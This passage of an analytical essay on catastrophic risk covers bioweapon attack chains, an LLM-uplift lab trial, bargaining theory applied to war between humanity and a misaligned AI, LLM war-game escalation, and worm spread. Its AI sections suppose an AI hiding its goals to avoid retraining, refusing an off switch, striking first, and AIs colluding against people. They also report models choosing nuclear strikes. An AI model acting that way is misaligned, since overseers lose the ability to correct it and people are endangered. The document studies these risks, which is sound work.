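The steps of an attack are unlikely to be equally hard. Suppose a weak attacker succeeds 90% of the time at four steps and once in a thousand tries at the fifth. Making the four easy steps certain would raise the overall chance of success by only about half, but raising the chance at the fifth step to one in ten would multiply the overall chance by 100. Sandberg and Nelson find that the most difficult step is the main limit on attackers. The effect of AI then depends on whether it helps with that step, and good results on other tasks would be poor evidence that it does.

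Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that the hardest step in making a biological agent that could cause a global catastrophe is testing how it spreads. Such an agent would have to spread by itself and be new to the defenders. Its spread depends mostly on the people, animals and surroundings it meets, so its designers can't calculate it from the agent alone. They would need large, expensive tests, which Montague estimates to be tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier steps. On this view, only well-resourced groups that intend harm could succeed, and a superintelligent AI would not remove the obstacle because it would still lack the necessary data about the world.

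Montague gives no measurements to support those factors. He also says Sandberg and Nelson argue that numerous weak attackers make up most of the danger, but they expect this only if the chain is short. His own argument is about new pathogens. He thinks an outbreak of a known disease would do less damage because doctors could recognise it and would already have vaccines and treatments. That may keep such an outbreak from becoming a global catastrophe, but it could still kill more people than any terrorist attack has.

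The experts Righetti interviewed mostly rejected the idea of a single barrier. They compared the defences to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, so the effects of removing several multiply. Part of the disagreement comes from the size of the event, since Righetti counts an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths, while Montague has the possible end of civilisation in mind. A weak attacker might overcome every barrier to causing such an epidemic and still have no prospect of ending civilisation.

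### Whether the people most able to kill are the least willing

The chain and the example of the two limits leave out any link between ability and motive. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that the two "may even be negatively correlated". Someone able to release a plague is probably a highly trained biologist with a stable personality and a promising career, and so has a lot to lose. A disturbed loner may want to kill many people but lack the skill and discipline. Amodei fears that AI will break this correlation by giving the loner the biologist's ability. Jenkins had made a similar point about groups, judging that the most capable were also the most careful.

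Suppose that in a population of 10 million, 10,000 people could carry out a mass killing and 1,000 would want to. If ability and motive are independent, we expect one person to have both. If able people are a tenth as likely as average to want to kill, we expect 0.1, and if they are ten times as likely, we expect 10. If AI then made everyone able, all 1,000 who want to kill could do so. That is 1,000 times as many people as before if ability and motive were independent, 10,000 times as many if they were negatively correlated, and 100 times as many if they were positively correlated. A negative correlation therefore means that the past was safer than independence would predict, and that the increase from AI would be proportionally larger.

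Amodei acknowledges the known exceptions. Ted Kaczynski was a mathematician, Bruce Ivins, whom the FBI suspected of the 2001 anthrax attacks, was a biodefence researcher, and Aum included trained scientists. These cases show that ability and murderous intent can occur together, but they are a poor test of how the two are correlated. Only attackers with some ability get far enough to become famous, so the list would look much the same whether the correlation were positive or negative. A proper test would compare how often skilled and unskilled people form such an intention, including those who never act.

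General education is also a weak substitute for specialist training. Mohamed Atta, who led the September 11 hijackers, had a degree in urban planning. His case shows that educated people with prospects can commit mass murder, but he had no training that would have helped with a biological weapon.

Righetti's estimates point in the opposite direction from Amodei's. He modelled attacks by individuals and groups of up to five, and estimated that people with doctorates in laboratory biology attempt attacks at ten times the yearly rate of science and engineering graduates. The last column of the table multiplies his figures to give the number of attempts per century by people able to make a virus. This number includes attempts in which the attackers are caught or no outbreak follows. The AI scenario assumes much better help with laboratory work and planning.

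| Group | People | Able to make a virus, without → with AI | Would try each year, per million | Able attempts per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorates in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 20% → 40% | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.9 → 1.8 |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 1% → 11% | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.6 → 13 |
| Others | 200 million | 0.1% → 1% | 0.01 → 0.02 | 0.2 → 4 |

With AI, the total rises from 1.7 attempts per century to about 19. Biologists account for about half of the attempts without AI and a tenth with it, although Righetti assumes they are the group most inclined to try. So Amodei's worry about unskilled attackers holds if unskilled people are numerous and AI gives them enough ability, even if ability and the inclination to attack aren't negatively correlated.

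Righetti's attempt rates are judgements based on sparse evidence, and they don't measure motive. He doubles the rate for the two less skilled groups when AI assistance is available, presumably because people are more willing to try when they think they might succeed. Biologists could try more often for the same reason, even if they are less inclined to kill than the average person.

In his full model, the yearly chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic is 0.15% without such AI and 1.0% with it. The 90% ranges overlap, at 0.02% to 1.4% without it and 0.15% to 13% with it. Six experts and five experienced forecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower central estimates, 0.1% without it and 0.6% with it.

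Larger claims about wider access depend on assumptions about the people who gain it. In an interview quoted in *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of posts critical of high risk estimates, the philosopher Toby Ord said that the pool of people who could include someone with omnicidal tendencies might become thousands or millions of times larger. Risk would grow by the same factor only if the newcomers were as likely to want a catastrophe as the people who already had the technology. In Righetti's scenario, the number of people able to make a virus and avoid being stopped grows about elevenfold, from 89,000 to 981,000.

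Amodei thinks the best objection to his argument is that unskilled attackers may not use the ability that AI gives them. A biological attack could infect the attacker, wouldn't satisfy someone with military fantasies, and is hard to aim at particular people. It might also take months of patience that most disturbed individuals don't have. He would bet that an attack won't happen as soon as it becomes widely possible.

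He still considers this weak protection, because the motive has to arise only once. If a million able people each had a one in 100 million chance of attacking in a given year, the chance of at least one attack would be 1% a year and 63% over a century. The objection is stronger for unskilled loners than for organised terrorists, who have shown that they can spend years on a plan.

### What AI assistance has added so far

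Language models do well on written biology tests, but those tests don't measure whether a beginner can use the models' advice at a laboratory bench. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and their filters for dangerous biological content were switched off.

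Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. They attempted five tasks that together approximate producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use, and they could try each task as often as they liked. The assessors who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

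The main measure was completion of the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with language models succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). With only nine successes, the trial could not detect a modest effect. The 95% interval for the ratio between the groups runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have greatly hindered participants or substantially helped them.

Other results favoured the language models. In growing cells, one of the easier tasks, 69% of the participants with models succeeded, against 55% without, and they did so about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and for 21 of them, more participants with models reached the step. The researchers estimated, in an analysis of all the tasks combined that they chose after the trial, that access to language models multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42,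 with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

The models helped least where participants needed help most. In one of the harder tasks, they often gave wrong genetic sequences and recommended unsuitable materials. Participants who used them ordered supplies sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because video conveys hand movements better than text does. This fits Sandberg and Nelson's result about the most difficult step. If most people fail at another step, improving their odds of growing cells adds little to the number who finish.

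Amodei reports that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested that models were already "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The interval that Hong and colleagues estimated for laboratory tasks like those in the trial includes doubling but not tripling. The two claims may not conflict, since Amodei doesn't specify the areas and some may involve planning instead of laboratory work.

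The trial also bears on Righetti's scenario, and he was one of its senior authors. His threshold for laboratory assistance would be met if a randomised trial showed AI enabling an extra 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza. The success counts in this trial give a 95% interval for the difference between the groups, from about 10 percentage points lower with language models to 7 points higher. Mid-2025 models therefore probably fell short of the threshold, to the extent that these tasks and participants are comparable to the ones he described.

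The trial gave participants a laboratory and materials and required no secrecy, which would make success easier for them than for a criminal. But a real attacker might work for longer than eight weeks, recruit someone with experience, or care more about the outcome than a volunteer does. The five successes without language models also show that a few beginners can get through difficult procedures with no help beyond the internet, so limited ability was not an absolute barrier for ordinary people even before AI.

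Developers have released more capable models since the trial, so its results set no upper limit on how much current models can help. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that models without safeguards were probably nearing the point where they could guide someone with a science degree outside biology through the whole process of producing a biological weapon. He was judging his own company's products and did not include the evidence in the essay. Repeating the trial with current models would test his claim much better than more written exams would.

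Anthropic responded to the risk by adding a classifier, a separate program that blocks answers about biological weapons. It makes up nearly 5% of the cost of running some models. No law requires companies to keep such filters, and Amodei worries that competition will lead some companies to drop them to save money. For attackers who rely on commercial models, the limit on their ability therefore depends partly on whether companies keep paying for filters.

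## Why wars usually stop short of the worst they could do

Governments at war often do less damage than they could. In the Korean War, the United States didn't use its nuclear weapons, and it fought China for more than two years without either country invading the other. Limits on one attacker's aims and abilities only partly explain this. Each side can also hurt the other or offer it something, so both have a reason to settle.

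### The bargain both sides prefer

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why governments fight over things they could have shared. Fighting destroys lives and property, so whatever the outcome of a war, both sides would have been better off agreeing to that outcome beforehand.

Suppose A and B dispute a prize worth 1, such as a piece of territory. If they fight, A has a 60% chance of winning all of it. A loses 0.1 from the fighting itself and B loses 0.15, whoever wins. A therefore expects 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from war, and B expects 0.4 − 0.15 = 0.25. A prefers any settlement that gives it more than 0.5. B prefers any settlement that leaves it more than 0.25, so A must get less than 0.75. Any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.75 is better for both sides than war.

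If p is A's chance of winning and c_A and c_B are each side's costs of war, the range of settlements both sides prefer to war runs from p − c_A to p + c_B. Its width is the total cost of the war, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a settlement. Fearon measures costs against the value of the prize, so the same number of deaths counts for less when a government cares more about winning.

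The result depends on two further assumptions. First, the sides must be able to divide the prize. Fearon thinks they usually can, if necessary by adding money or linking the dispute to another one. The United States bought Alaska from Russia, and Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. Second, leaders must not prefer an even chance of everything or nothing to a certain half. Fearon names Hitler as a possible exception. If both sides dislike risk, they will both prefer some settlements to war, even if fighting would do no harm and use no resources.

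### How fighting leads to a settlement

Governments may still fight because they disagree about who would win. Suppose B thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, while A still puts its own chance at 60%. After subtracting 0.15 for its losses from fighting, B expects 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55 from war, so it won't let A have more than 0.45. A insists on at least 0.5, so no split satisfies both. This happens whenever the sum of the two estimates exceeds 1 by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

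Fearon argues that fully rational leaders with the same information would make the same estimate of how a war would turn out. They disagree because each side knows things the other doesn't, such as its own plans or how long its people would put up with a war. The two sides can't simply tell each other, because a weak government would gain by claiming to be strong. Baliga and Sjöström (2024) conclude in *Causes of War* that no bargaining procedure can guarantee peace when the sides have different information about the balance of power.

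Fighting can supply the missing information, since a government can't bluff as easily on a battlefield as in a negotiation. If early defeats reduce B's estimate of its chance of winning from 70% to 50%, B will concede up to 0.65, and both sides will accept any split that gives A between 0.5 and 0.65. Fighting also uses up soldiers, money and public support. If the cost of carrying on doubles for both sides, the original range of settlements also doubles, from 0.25 of the prize to 0.5.

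Governments can also limit a war while it lasts, often without any formal agreement. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein describes this as a game. If both sides fight a limited war, each gets a payoff of 0.4. If both fight a total war, each gets 0.1. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. A side does better by holding back only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same.

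Each side therefore needs some reason to expect restraint from the other. Goldstein follows the economist Thomas Schelling, who argued that these expectations form around conspicuous lines that both sides recognise, such as a coastline or the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons. Once one side crosses such a line, the other has little reason to expect it to stop at any particular point after that.

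### When no settlement forms

Even governments that agree about who would win may fight if one can't trust the other's promises. Suppose A and B will divide a prize worth 1 this year and another worth 1 next year, and the winner of a war this year takes both. B is growing stronger, so A's chance of winning will fall from 80% now to 20% next year. As before, fighting takes 0.1 from A and 0.15 from B. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5 to A and 0.2 × 2 − 0.15 = 0.25 to B.

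A deal that gives A 1.6 over the two years and B 0.4 would be better for both than a war now. But A can receive at most 1 this year, so B would have to hand over 0.6 next year and keep 0.4. By then B could expect 0.8 − 0.15 = 0.65 from a war, so it would break the deal. B would concede at most 0.35 next year, which limits A to 1.35 from peace, so A does better by attacking now.

Fearon argues that preventive wars happen because states can't make binding promises, and that a shift in power alone wouldn't cause them. Goldstein gives the example of Israel's 1981 attack on an Iraqi nuclear reactor, before Iraq could develop nuclear weapons.

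The model also treats each government as a single decision-maker. Fearon acknowledges that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm, but he leaves such cases aside, even though they matter for how wars end. Suppose a settlement would leave a country with 40% of the prize and its leader in prison. A leader who cares only about staying in power would prefer a 10% chance of victory to that settlement, however many more people would die.

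Sometimes the side doing the killing doesn't want a settlement. Nazi Germany murdered about six million Jews. In 1944, when Germany was losing the war, German and Hungarian authorities still deported more than 400,000 Jews from Hungary in about two months, most of them to Auschwitz. The Nazi leadership wanted the victims dead, so the victims as a group could offer no concession that would have satisfied it. Germany's military defeat ended the killing. Fearon assumes that both sides lose something by fighting, so his model doesn't cover an attacker who counts the deaths as a gain.

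### How escalation produces a casualty tail

A process that usually stops but sometimes keeps growing produces many small wars and a few vast ones. Suppose a war begins with 1,000 deaths among combatants. Each time the toll doubles, the war has the same chance q of doubling again before it ends. The chance that it doubles k times is then q^k, which gives a power law with tail exponent

α = −log₂ q

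With q = 0.7, about half of all wars end before 4,000 deaths, and α is about 0.51, which is close to several published estimates for war.

The same value of q, 0.7, closely matches two estimates from Bear Braumoeller's book *Only the Dead*. He puts the chance that any given war escalates to at least twice the size of the Second World War at 1 in 200, and the chance that it kills at least 8 billion people at 3 in 10,000. About 16 million combatants died in the Second World War. Reaching twice that toll takes about 15 doublings, and 0.7^15 is about 1 in 210. Reaching 8 billion takes about 23 doublings, and 0.7^23 is about 2.7 in 10,000. The table shows how these chances depend on q.

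| Chance of each further doubling | Tail exponent α | Chance of at least 16 million deaths | Chance of at least 8 billion deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.74 | 0.08% | 0.0008% |
| 70% | 0.51 | 0.7% | 0.03% |
| 80% | 0.32 | 4.4% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 0.15 | 23% | 9% |

Raising q from 70% to 80% makes a war that kills 8 billion people about 20 times more likely, so an attacker somewhat less inclined to settle would have a much heavier casualty tail. Better targeting, by contrast, can make every attack larger without changing the exponent.

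Braumoeller's figure for 8 billion deaths is a weak guide to the risk of extinction. The data behind it count only combatant deaths, and no war could have 8 billion combatants. The calculation also assumes that nothing makes a very large war more likely to stop. If exhaustion, for example, cut the chance of each further doubling in deaths from 70% to 50% above 16 million, the chance of reaching 8 billion would fall about twentyfold, to 1.3 in 100,000. Only the two world wars came near 16 million deaths, so there is too little data to tell whether the chance of doubling falls, stays the same or rises beyond that point.

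### Whether an AI would bargain

Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AI systems that have goals in conflict with people's, can reason strategically, and are roughly as powerful as humanity. He argues that the usual causes of war would be especially strong between such systems and people.

Both sides would find it hard to estimate who would win. A score on an AI test doesn't translate into a chance of winning a war, and there is no earlier war of this kind to learn from. People might also assume that AI systems will always be obedient tools, and so treat their own victory as certain. If they also expect a war to bring them losses worth 15% of the prize, they will insist on at least 85% of it. An AI that expects a 30% chance of winning and losses worth 10% of the prize will insist on at least 20%. The two demands add up to 105% of the prize, so no settlement is possible.

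Promises would be difficult too, because AI systems may keep getting more powerful, perhaps suddenly. Humanity would be in A's position in the two-year example, with a reason to act before the balance shifted. An AI that expected this might strike first. Some of the most obvious compromises would also shift power. An AI that accepted an off switch, for example, would be much less able to enforce the rest of the agreement.

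Goldstein also expects a war between humans and AI systems to have few of Schelling's conspicuous lines. The AI systems may have no civilians or cities, which would make mutual restraint hard to arrange. Their data centres may be in human cities, so attacking them would also kill people. He therefore thinks such a war could easily become total.

The model in his paper contains a small error. For an even chance of winning and a war that destroys a fifth of the prize, the formula puts both ends of the range at 0.4, but the range should run from 0.4 to 0.6. The error doesn't affect the argument about AI.

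Fearon's model also assumes the sides are already negotiating. A misaligned AI that was still weaker than humanity might be safer saying nothing, because an opening offer would reveal goals that its developers could remove by retraining it. Human governments seldom face this problem, since their rivals already know they exist and roughly what they want.

One reply is that trade could make peace more valuable. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein argue for giving AI systems basic private law rights, including the rights to own property and make contracts, because trade creates a great deal of value in the long run while violence destroys it. Suppose peace brings trade worth 0.2 to each side in the example above. People will then settle for 0.65 and the AI for nothing beyond the trade, so a settlement becomes possible even though people still overestimate their chances. In the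 2026 version, Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights are "not a panacea" and that catastrophic conflict could still occur.

Trade protects people only while an AI gains more from it than from taking what they have. If machines can do all the work that people do, human labour is worth little to the AI, and people may have little else to sell. Legal rights also depend on someone enforcing them. Courts could hold an AI to a contract while humans controlled the police and the computers, but they might not be able to after a large shift in power.

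Another reply is that AI systems might be better than people at keeping promises. DiGiovanni, in *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, suggests that advanced AIs might be able to bargain with each other using credible commitments that humans can't make. For instance, one AI might let another inspect the code that determines how it will behave. This would reassure people less, because they can't yet reliably predict an AI's behaviour by examining its internal workings. People would also have to convince the AI that they wouldn't retrain it or shut it down later. Two AIs that trusted each other could reach a settlement that left people out. The ability to make binding promises would also make threats more credible.

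### When fighting costs one side almost nothing

A reader of the introduction to *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which Goldstein posted online, objected that an AI catastrophe might be more like a hurricane than a war with a rival. The reader compared people facing such an AI to ants facing humans, and thought that finding a way to bargain would do little to help the ants survive. Goldstein largely accepts this for AI systems much stronger than humanity and leaves them out of his analysis. The stronger side loses less from fighting as the gap in power grows, so a theory based on those losses is of little use in such cases.

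The table applies Fearon's formula to this case, with A as the AI and B as humanity. B's cost is 0.15 throughout.

| Situation | A's chance of winning | A's cost | Shares for A that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 60% | 0.1 | 0.5 to 0.75 |
| Fighting costs A nothing | 60% | 0 | 0.6 to 0.75 |
| Fighting costs A nothing and it is almost sure to win | 99% | 0 | 0.99 to 1 |
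| Fighting is worth 0.2 to A in itself | 60% | −0.2 | None |

Peace is still possible when A's cost of war falls to zero, because B still wants to avoid the war and can offer A a larger share of the prize. If A is also almost certain to win, peace is possible only if B gives up at least 99% of the prize.

People might be able to live on the remaining 1%, depending on what the prize includes, but only if the AI left it to them. An indifferent optimizer has no reason of its own to do so, and would take the last 1% once it stood to gain more than it lost by taking it. If the AI kept growing stronger, it would have less and less to lose. Any promise it made would have the same weakness as B's promise in the two-year example.

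The last row describes an optimizing adversary, which gains from the damage itself. A would need at least 0.8 to give up the war, but B would concede at most 0.75. Settlement becomes impossible once A's gain from fighting exceeds B's loss. The model then resembles genocide more than ordinary war, and only defence or defeat would stop the attacker.

### Language models in simulated crises

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of how language models behave in simulated wars. Eight copies of the same model each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each day a country could choose up to three of 27 actions, from trade agreements to nuclear attack, and could also send messages. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences and didn't mention a simulation.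 They tested five models in three scenarios, running each combination ten times, and scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

All five models escalated at the start, and none showed a statistically significant fall in its escalation score in any scenario. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 escalated most. In the neutral scenario, which had no initial conflict, its average score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, an increase of 156%, not the 256% that Rivera and colleagues report. GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. A low rate per decision can still make a catastrophe likely over a whole war. Nuclear attacks made up only 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral scenario, but with eight countries acting for two weeks, they averaged 1.2 per simulation.

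A version of GPT-4 that had not been trained to follow instructions and avoid harm was far more violent, and about 7% of its actions were nuclear attacks. The explanation it generated for one attack was that many countries have nuclear weapons, followed by "We have it! Let's use it." Rivera and colleagues present the work as a proof of concept and warn that the results depend on how they wrote the prompts. All five models are now several generations old.

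*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a simpler conflict. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed countries in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced what they would do and then secretly chose their real action from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns.

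In 95% of the games, at least one player reached the part of the scale that begins with limited use of nuclear weapons. That part also includes two threats of a larger attack, so the figure may overstate how often players used the weapons. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once. In the other two cases, GPT-5.2 chose a severe but lesser nuclear option, and a rule for accidents, which sometimes replaced a player's action with a more extreme one, turned it into all-out war.

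No player chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear threats and attacks. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models without a deadline but won six of eight with one. With a deadline, its median peak rose from 175 to 900 on the scale, where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Payne suggests that training had given the model a preference for restraint that pressure could overcome.

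The absence of concessions is weak evidence of whether these models would bargain in Fearon's sense. In Payne's game, the side that took the more aggressive action usually gained territory at the other's expense. Combat wore down both sides' forces but didn't reduce the territory available to the winner. No settlement could leave both players better off, so the game had no equivalent of the range from 0.5 to 0.75 in Fearon's model.

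The prompts also pushed the players towards escalation. In one, the players read that backing down would cause allies to defect, and in another that hesitating would mean total annihilation. The leaders also had assigned personalities, and one was described as unpredictable and very willing to take risks. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. The prompts didn't determine the outcome alone, since in one game two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond announcing that they were considering nuclear weapons, while other pairs escalated much further in the same scenario.

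The effect of deadlines is also uncertain, because the games with deadlines used different scenarios, including threats to a country's survival. Payne acknowledges this and says 21 games are too few for firm statistical conclusions. No humans played the same game, so we can't tell whether people would have escalated less. In a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues, which Payne cites, language models in a simulated crisis between the United States and China were significantly more aggressive than national security experts and very sensitive to how the researchers framed the scenario.

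The models in these experiments were also playing assigned roles in a fictional crisis, with none of their own goals at stake. A misaligned AI deciding whether to attack people would be pursuing its own goal and might behave quite differently. A better test of bargaining would make war damaging to both players, let them make and break agreements, and put people through the same crises.

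## What computer worms show about harm that spreads by itself

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another without anyone's help. The attacker only has to decide once, to release it, whereas a government at war has to keep choosing to escalate and commit more resources each time. After release, the number of machines a worm reaches depends mostly on how many have the weakness it exploits. Worms are therefore a precedent for attacks whose size doesn't depend on the attacker's effort, although nearly all the harm they have done has been financial.

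### How a worm grows

Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, modelled the spread of Code Red, a worm that attacked web servers in July 2001. Let a be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected. Let K be the number of machines that one infected machine finds and infects per unit of time at the start. The worm tries addresses at random, and as it spreads, more of its tries hit machines that already have it. Only the share 1 − a is still available, so

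da/dt = K a (1 − a)

This is the logistic equation, which also describes simple epidemics. While a is small, the number of infected machines doubles every (ln 2)/K. Growth then slows and stops once the worm has infected every vulnerable machine. The model assumes that nobody repairs or disconnects a machine during the outbreak and that every copy spreads equally fast.

Code Red's first outbreak fitted an initial growth rate of K = 1.8 per hour, but when the worm became active again on 1 August, K was only 0.7. Random tries succeed less often when there are fewer vulnerable servers, so Staniford and colleagues concluded that owners had repaired more than half of the vulnerable servers in between.

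Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft database software in January 2003, was far faster. In *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. They counted about 75,000 infected machines, a lower bound. Going from one machine to 75,000 takes 16.2 doublings, or about 140 seconds at that rate. In the logistic model, the worm has infected only half of them by then, because many later attempts reach machines that are already infected. The table gives the model's results for an outbreak starting from one machine.

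| Outbreak | Vulnerable machines | K | Doubling time | Half infected after | 90% infected after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red, July 2001 | 359,000 | 1.8 per hour | 23 minutes | 7.1 hours | 8.3 hours |
| Slammer | 75,000 | 4.9 per minute | 8.5 seconds | 2.3 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| Slammer with 1,000 times as many victims | 75 million | 4.9 per minute | 8.5 seconds | 3.7 minutes | 4.2 minutes |

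A thousand times as many victims would cost the author no extra work and the worm less than a minute and a half. The true delay would be shorter still, since K rises when vulnerable machines are more common. (Moore and colleagues give Slammer's rate as 7 infections per minute, but that is the number of doublings per minute. Their doubling time of 37 minutes for Code Red doesn't match K = 1.8 either.)

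The real outbreak spread more slowly than the model predicted. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. Each copy sent out probes as fast as its connection allowed, so the copies soon competed for the same bandwidth, and some networks failed under the load. Early on, the average copy sent about 4,000 probes a second. At that rate, 75,000 copies would have sent 300 million probes a second, but the total peaked at about 55 million, roughly three minutes after the start.

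The author's mistakes mattered less. Because of errors in the code, each copy could reach only some Internet addresses. But the copies started from different points and together covered nearly all of them, so the worm still reached most of its possible victims. Network operators began to block its traffic within an hour, but by then almost nothing was left to infect.

Slammer carried no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone disrupted cash machines, led airlines to cancel flights, and knocked out data-entry terminals at an emergency call centre in Bellevue, Washington. In a statement from the San Diego Supercomputer Center, Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, said a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. The worm's author had little control over how many machines it reached, but chose what it did to each one.

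### What set the size of four worms

In 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that he seems to have wanted to spread quietly. It checked whether each machine already had a copy. Since a machine's owner could fake the answer, the worm installed itself one time in seven even when the answer was yes. Morris had badly underestimated how often machines would be checked, and copies piled up until the computers were too slow to use. The usual estimate, itself a rough guess, is that the worm affected about 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the Internet, although Johansmeyer (2024), in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes*, writes that it took down the whole Internet.

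The Morris worm did more damage than Morris wanted, which makes it an exception to the rule that an attack's toll is the smaller of what the attacker wants to do and what the attacker can do. An attacker's restraint is weaker protection against attacks that spread by themselves, because the attacker can misjudge the result and can't easily stop the spread.

The Conficker worm, which appeared in 2008, infected millions of Windows computers and let its creators send them new instructions. They are known to have used it only briefly, to send spam and sell fake antivirus software. By then a group of companies and researchers had blocked many of the web addresses through which the creators controlled it, and the publicity must have made further use riskier. We can't tell how much of this limited use was due to caution and how much to lost control. Criminals also have a reason not to destroy infected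 computers, since they earn money only while the machines work, but an optimizing adversary would not share that reason.

The WannaCry worm of 2017 encrypted people's files and demanded payment, and within days it had reached hundreds of thousands of computers in about 150 countries. Each copy first tried to contact an unregistered web address and shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, registered the address on the first day to track the worm, without knowing that this would stop it. Nobody outside the group that wrote WannaCry knows for certain why the check was there. A nearly identical worm without the check would have kept spreading, so WannaCry's recorded damage is a poor guide to how much damage the group was able to do.

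The American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, a 2017 worm that entered Ukraine through an update to a local accounting program. It then spread automatically inside company networks. Multinational firms with offices in Ukraine, such as the shipping company Maersk, carried it to other countries, so the damage spread beyond the attackers' chosen target. It looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not recover their data. The White House put the worldwide damage at $10 billion, which Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, considers the most credible estimate.

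### The worst case and the losses so far

In 2004 Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson estimated that the worst plausible worm, attacking services that most Windows computers ran, could do $50 billion of damage to the United States. *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion* (Bekker, 2004) describes the calculation as crude. The estimate is about $65 billion in 2017 prices, more than six times the damage that NotPetya did worldwide.

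No worm on record has combined the reach and the destructiveness of that scenario. Slammer and Conficker reached many machines but destroyed little. NotPetya destroyed data, mainly in organisations with some connection to Ukraine. There is no obvious technical reason why one worm couldn't do both. But the people able to write such worms have mostly wanted money, attention or damage to a particular enemy, and a worldwide worm that wipes data serves none of these aims well.

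NANOG's *Worst cast worm damage estimates*, a message to a mailing list for network operators, lists the firm mi2g's damage estimates for older worms, including $37.1 billion for Sobig and $22.6 billion for MyDoom. Sobig was an ordinary email worm, yet its estimate is about three-quarters of the damage in the worst case that two experts could imagine. mi2g's figures are probably too high, and the message describes the firm as well known but "not necessarily well respected".

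Poor estimates like these affect the whole historical record. Johansmeyer collected 93 published estimates for 24 events since 1998 that each cost at least $800 million in 2025 prices. Many came from popular articles that gave no method. For ten events he found only one estimate, or several identical ones. He set aside the FBI's figure of $80 million for the Melissa virus as an outlier. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, note that 82% of the total losses in Johansmeyer's data occurred between 1998 and 2004, so the oldest estimates largely determine the shape of the tail.

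NotPetya cost more than 14 of the 24 events on Johansmeyer's list. But the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* puts its cost at $11.9 billion after inflation, roughly 30% below the average of 21 events that together cost up to $310.4 billion. (Those totals imply an average of $14.8 billion, which would put NotPetya 20% below.) An event can cost more than most others and still fall below the average if a few enormous events make up much of the total. A heavy tail would produce this pattern, but so would a few inflated estimates.

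If the old figures are even roughly right, attackers' resources have had little to do with the size of the loss. Johansmeyer, in *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, attributes $40 billion in losses over 26 years to states, about an eighth of the $310.4 billion total. States have by far the most money and skilled people, yet individuals and criminals would account for most of the damage. However, states may have aimed more narrowly, and the split is unreliable because it is uncertain who wrote the older worms.

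Worst-case forecasts have spread further apart since 2004. The insurance market Lloyd's of London published a scenario in which an attack on the financial system costs the world $3.5 trillion over five years. Another group modelled six extreme scenarios and, according to Henderson and colleagues, found losses between $0.7 billion and $35 billion. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* describes the losses in those six scenarios as generally insurable, with significant uncertainty. The highest of these figures is 5,000 times the lowest, partly because they describe different events.

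Johansmeyer argues that a cyber catastrophe can cost only so much because its damage is reversible. After a hurricane, repair crews have to reach and rebuild tens of thousands of separate places, while a company can often restore its software and data from copies. This is a good reason to expect lower financial losses, but reversibility offers little protection against deaths, since restoring a hospital's computers doesn't help a patient who died during the outage.

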